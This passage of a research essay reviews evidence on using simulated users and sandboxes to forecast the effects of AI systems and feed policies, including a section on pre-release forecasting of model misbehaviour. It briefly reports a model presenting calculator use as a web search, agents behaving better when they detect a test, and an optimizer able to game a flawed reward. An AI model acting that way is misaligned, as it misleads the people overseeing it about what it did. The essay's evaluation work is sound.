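Dave and colleagues organized their validation around Sargent's framework and claimed accuracy only for the direction of each effect and the order of the conditions, not for the sizes of the effects. They then looked for changes that would overturn the result. When they replaced the language models with simple rules, the direction stayed the same on 12 of 13 benchmarks. When private benchmarks kept the public scoring weights, the stable pattern disappeared. Two other language models gave similar results, though with only three runs per condition.

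None of these checks compares the simulation with a real market, because nobody can observe the same market under a different policy. The checks also suggest that the language models contributed little to the main finding. Rescoring the developers' final capabilities with the private weights, which the researchers wrote themselves, reproduces the direction of all 13 changes.

Other outcomes were much less stable. One developer finished with anywhere from 7% to 81% of the market, depending largely on when safety incidents occurred. Dave and colleagues call their simulation a hypothesis generator, and that description seems right.

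### Simulated users compared with real ones

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest warning about using agents in place of people. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them to name relevant conditions and choose a level of care. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

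When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, while the control group did so in just under half, judging by the published odds ratio. Simulated patients played by GPT-4o named one in 60.7% of cases when using the chatbots. A developer who compared those simulated patients with the real control group would have concluded that the chatbots helped, when they made people worse at this task.

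Real users often left out symptoms, and they didn't reliably pick the correct suggestion when a chatbot offered several. The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing information, but that needs testing on people too.

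Simulated customers have similar problems. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that handles shop requests such as returns. Switching only the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. On tasks where every simulated customer had failed, real Americans succeeded 31% of the time. Some of that difference probably comes from how the tasks were selected, since Seshadri and colleagues chose them after only five simulated attempts at each.

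The average error across difficulty levels was 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A sandbox could therefore miss a problem that mainly affects one group.

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tested whether language models could reproduce people's decisions to rely on AI answers. In an earlier study, people had read the start of an answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the matter up. The best of the larger models misjudged the differences in reliance between subject areas, such as mathematics and law, by 8.3 points on average. Assuming no differences would have given an average error of 4.6 points. The models were older open ones, but simulated users in the ranking tests had also overestimated differences.

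*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested six language models and found that agents changed their positions about as much when they couldn't see one another's arguments as when they could. Changes of position in a simulated debate are therefore poor evidence of persuasion. Agents built from real participants in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll also failed to reproduce how the participants' opinions changed. Grisold and Schneider's comparison with discussions that had no chatbot should remove some of the change that occurs without persuasion, but the chatbot's text could still trigger changes that have little to do with its argument.

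*SimulatorArena* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side, using 909 conversations in which people worked with AI assistants on maths tutoring or writing documents. Simulated users with profiles of people's backgrounds and message styles rated the assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. That may be good enough to discard the weakest of several designs, but the ratings don't measure whether a student learned more maths.

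### Why AI deployments are harder to forecast than rankings

Researchers could at least compare simulated rankings with several large randomized experiments. The human studies above cover tasks that take minutes, while many worries about AI concern slower outcomes, such as dependence on a companion chatbot, loss of skills or lower wages. Few randomized experiments have measured these, and without results to compare against, researchers can't show that a simulation's forecasts are accurate.

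As with rankings, a sandbox that correctly forecasts what people do, such as how long they talk to a companion chatbot, might still be wrong about whether they become lonelier. It would also need to capture spillover, such as when one firm's use of AI forces its competitors to cut staff. The simulated voters in the Facebook comparison badly underestimated spillover, and nothing suggests that simulated employers would do better.

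People also learn how to use a new technology. They discover what a chatbot is good at, ask it different things and may come to trust it more or less. A language model simulating them learned mostly from text written before the product existed, so it has little record of how people react to it. Ranked feeds are more familiar to people, so a model has more to imitate when it simulates their users.

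AI changes faster than the research on it. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. By then, the chatbots they had tested were well behind the best available.

### Errors shared by the simulator and the system

If the same language model plays both the chatbot and its user, the simulated user may understand the chatbot better than a real user would. For example, if a medical chatbot gives ambiguous advice, a simulated patient running on the same model will probably interpret it as intended, while a real patient may not. The sandbox would then miss the kind of mistake it was supposed to find. In a simulation of persuasion, the simulated user may likewise find arguments generated by the same model unusually convincing.

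Using several models helps less than it seems to if they learned from similar data. If $n$ simulators each have an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With $\sigma=10$ percentage points and $\rho=0.6$, averaging the forecasts of five simulators reduces the typical error from 10 points to 8.2, and adding more simulators cannot reduce it below 7.7. Because the simulators' errors are correlated, their forecasts could agree closely and still all be wrong.

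There is little direct evidence of shared errors. Seshadri and colleagues got the steadiest results when GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer, but they compared only four customer models, with three runs each. In the medical study, GPT-4o played every patient, and these simulated patients predicted real people's choices of care hardly better when those people used GPT-4o than when they used Llama 3. The risk is plausible enough to justify simulating people with a different model from the agent's, but nobody has shown how large it is.

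### Searching for a policy inside a simulator

*PolicySim* describes a sandbox that both tests policies and searches for them. Its developers trained a small language model on the posts and actions of real Twitter users, then let an algorithm choose which posts to show to which agents. The algorithm receives a reward after each reaction and gradually favours the choices that have earned the highest rewards, while still trying some whose value is uncertain.

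For one goal, the reward was higher when an agent engaged with someone with a different view, and lower when the reply was toxic. In a simulated debate on anti-abortion legislation, the share of interactions between opposing views rose from 4% to 56%, and average toxicity fell from 0.056 to 0.039. For another goal, the algorithm adjusted how widely each user's posts spread, which reduced the misinformation ratio from 40% to 24%.

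These results come from the same simulator used to train the algorithm, and nobody showed the optimized feed to real people. The evidence of realism is also modest. Trained agents chose the same kind of action as the real user 66% of the time, compared with 61% for the untrained version of the same model.

The policy also had the unintended effect of moving the agents' average stance towards supporting the legislation, from 0.01 to 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1. *PolicySim* presents the stance figures as evidence of greater diversity of viewpoints, but the spread of opinion barely changed (a standard deviation of 0.48 instead of 0.47). Before adopting such a feed, a platform would want to know whether real users would shift in the same way. The reward is also flawed because it grows with the distance between the two agents' views, so an algorithm could increase its reward by pushing agents'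 views further apart and then connecting them.

Even with a sensible reward, searching favours policies that the simulator overrates. Suppose the true benefits of possible policies follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e=0.02$, and the simulator's errors follow a separate one with $\sigma_s=0.10$. If the simulator predicts a benefit of $p$, the expected true benefit is

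$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_e^2+\sigma_s^2}\,p=\frac{p}{26}$$

The best of five policies would have a predicted benefit of about 0.12 and a true benefit of about 0.005. The best of 1,000 would have a predicted benefit of 0.33 and a true benefit of 0.013. Searching more policies finds a slightly better one, but almost all of the increase in predicted benefit is error.

This example favors the simulator by assuming that its errors are the same typical size for every policy. A real search can reach policies unlike anything in the data behind the agents, and the errors are probably largest for those policies. In the simulated news feed described earlier, agents engaged overwhelmingly with the first few posts, so a search would select policies that put the posts to be promoted at the top, and the simulator would greatly overestimate the effect.

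One precaution is to test the chosen policy in a second simulator that the search did not use, preferably one running on a different model. Another is to limit the search to small variations on policies that people have already used. Neither replaces a trial on real users. The second simulator, for example, may share the errors of the first.

### When the agents are the subject

When the question is about AI agents themselves, such as whether a new coding agent will deceive its user or how trading agents will treat one another, a sandbox can run the actual model instead of having a model imitate people. The uncertainty is then about how well the sandbox matches real use. The agents may face different tasks and tools once deployed, and they may behave better in the sandbox if they can tell that it is a test.

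OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that largely avoids simulated users. The company takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. It counts how often the new model misbehaves in these replies, then counts again in real conversations after release. OpenAI says this work has already informed its deployment decisions.

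*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the full results. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the release. Across several releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is impressive compared with most simulations of people.

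But the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. They were closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 categories. Williams and colleagues emphasize the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer for 8 of those. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to be badly wrong when a rate has changed a lot, and nobody knows beforehand which rates will change.

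The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in the tools. Changes in what users wrote mattered less, though OpenAI acknowledges that people may adapt to a more capable model.

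Simulated settings can be made more realistic. OpenAI had a language model imitate the tools that coding agents use. At first, a judge mistook the simulated runs for real ones only 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator access to the original files and records of past tool responses raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell them apart. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all traditional tests.

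Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so OpenAI tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. Outside researchers could therefore use public data to make a rough independent check.

A good result in one setting may not carry over to another. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reports 2,400 runs of self-directed agents in simulated governance, healthcare, education and environmental work. The models' rankings changed with the simulated environment, and the paper warns that its benchmark does not certify a model for use.

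The distinction between agents as subjects and agents as stand-ins for people can also be unclear. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use "sandbox economy" to mean a market in which AI agents deal with one another, and they expect the one now emerging to be closely connected to the human economy. If agents bid for goods that people also need, a simulation containing only agents can show how they bid, but forecasting the harm to people also requires a model of those people.

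### What a sandbox is good enough for

The evidence a sandbox needs depends on its use.

| Use | What has to be right | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | The failure can really happen | Someone reproduces it outside the simulation |
| Generating hypotheses | The mechanism is plausible | The result survives other models, prompts and rules |
| Shortlisting designs | The order of the designs | Earlier rankings matched tests on people |
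| Forecasting the size of an effect | The size, for the relevant people and period | Forecasts made in advance that beat simple baselines |
| Approving a release | Serious harm is unlikely, including in small groups | Such a forecasting record, plus tests with real users and monitoring |

Finding failures requires the least evidence because a false alarm wastes only the time spent checking it. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A service that handled a billion messages a day could still produce nearly 5,000 such cases in that time.

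As with rankings, sandboxes are fast and can spare people a harmful trial. For example, it would be unethical to assign vulnerable people to use a chatbot to find out whether it encourages suicide. Before a release, there may also be no users to study. There may never be a controlled experiment on a change to a whole market, such as making every benchmark private.

Still, human tests sometimes cost less than people assume. Bean and colleagues collected their data in under eight weeks and paid participants £2.25 each, or roughly £3,000 in all. When a test costs that little, a sandbox should come first and help researchers decide what to test on people.

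### Using the release itself as a test

After testing a new feature in a sandbox and a small trial, a company can release it in stages, perhaps to a random 1% of users, then 10%, then almost everyone, while a randomized holdout group goes without it for several months. If researchers publish the sandbox's forecast before each stage, comparing users with and without the feature also tests the sandbox, and they can correct it before the next stage.

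Small effects require large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. For an effect of 0.03, similar to the effects of the new rankings on polarization, that is about 17,400 per group. If only a tenth of those invited answer the survey, the company has to invite about 174,000 in each. A large chatbot service could manage this, but a hospital could not.

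Holdouts can mismeasure effects too. If 40% of the holdout group use a competitor's chatbot with the same effect, the measured difference will be 60% of the true one. Effects on jobs or public opinion also reach people without the feature, so a company would have to assign whole workplaces or regions rather than individuals. OpenAI's checks after release have no randomized holdout, so they can measure how often a model misbehaves but not how it changes its users.

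A staged release also works only if the developer can stop it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't limit the model to 1% of users or withdraw it if the first results look bad.
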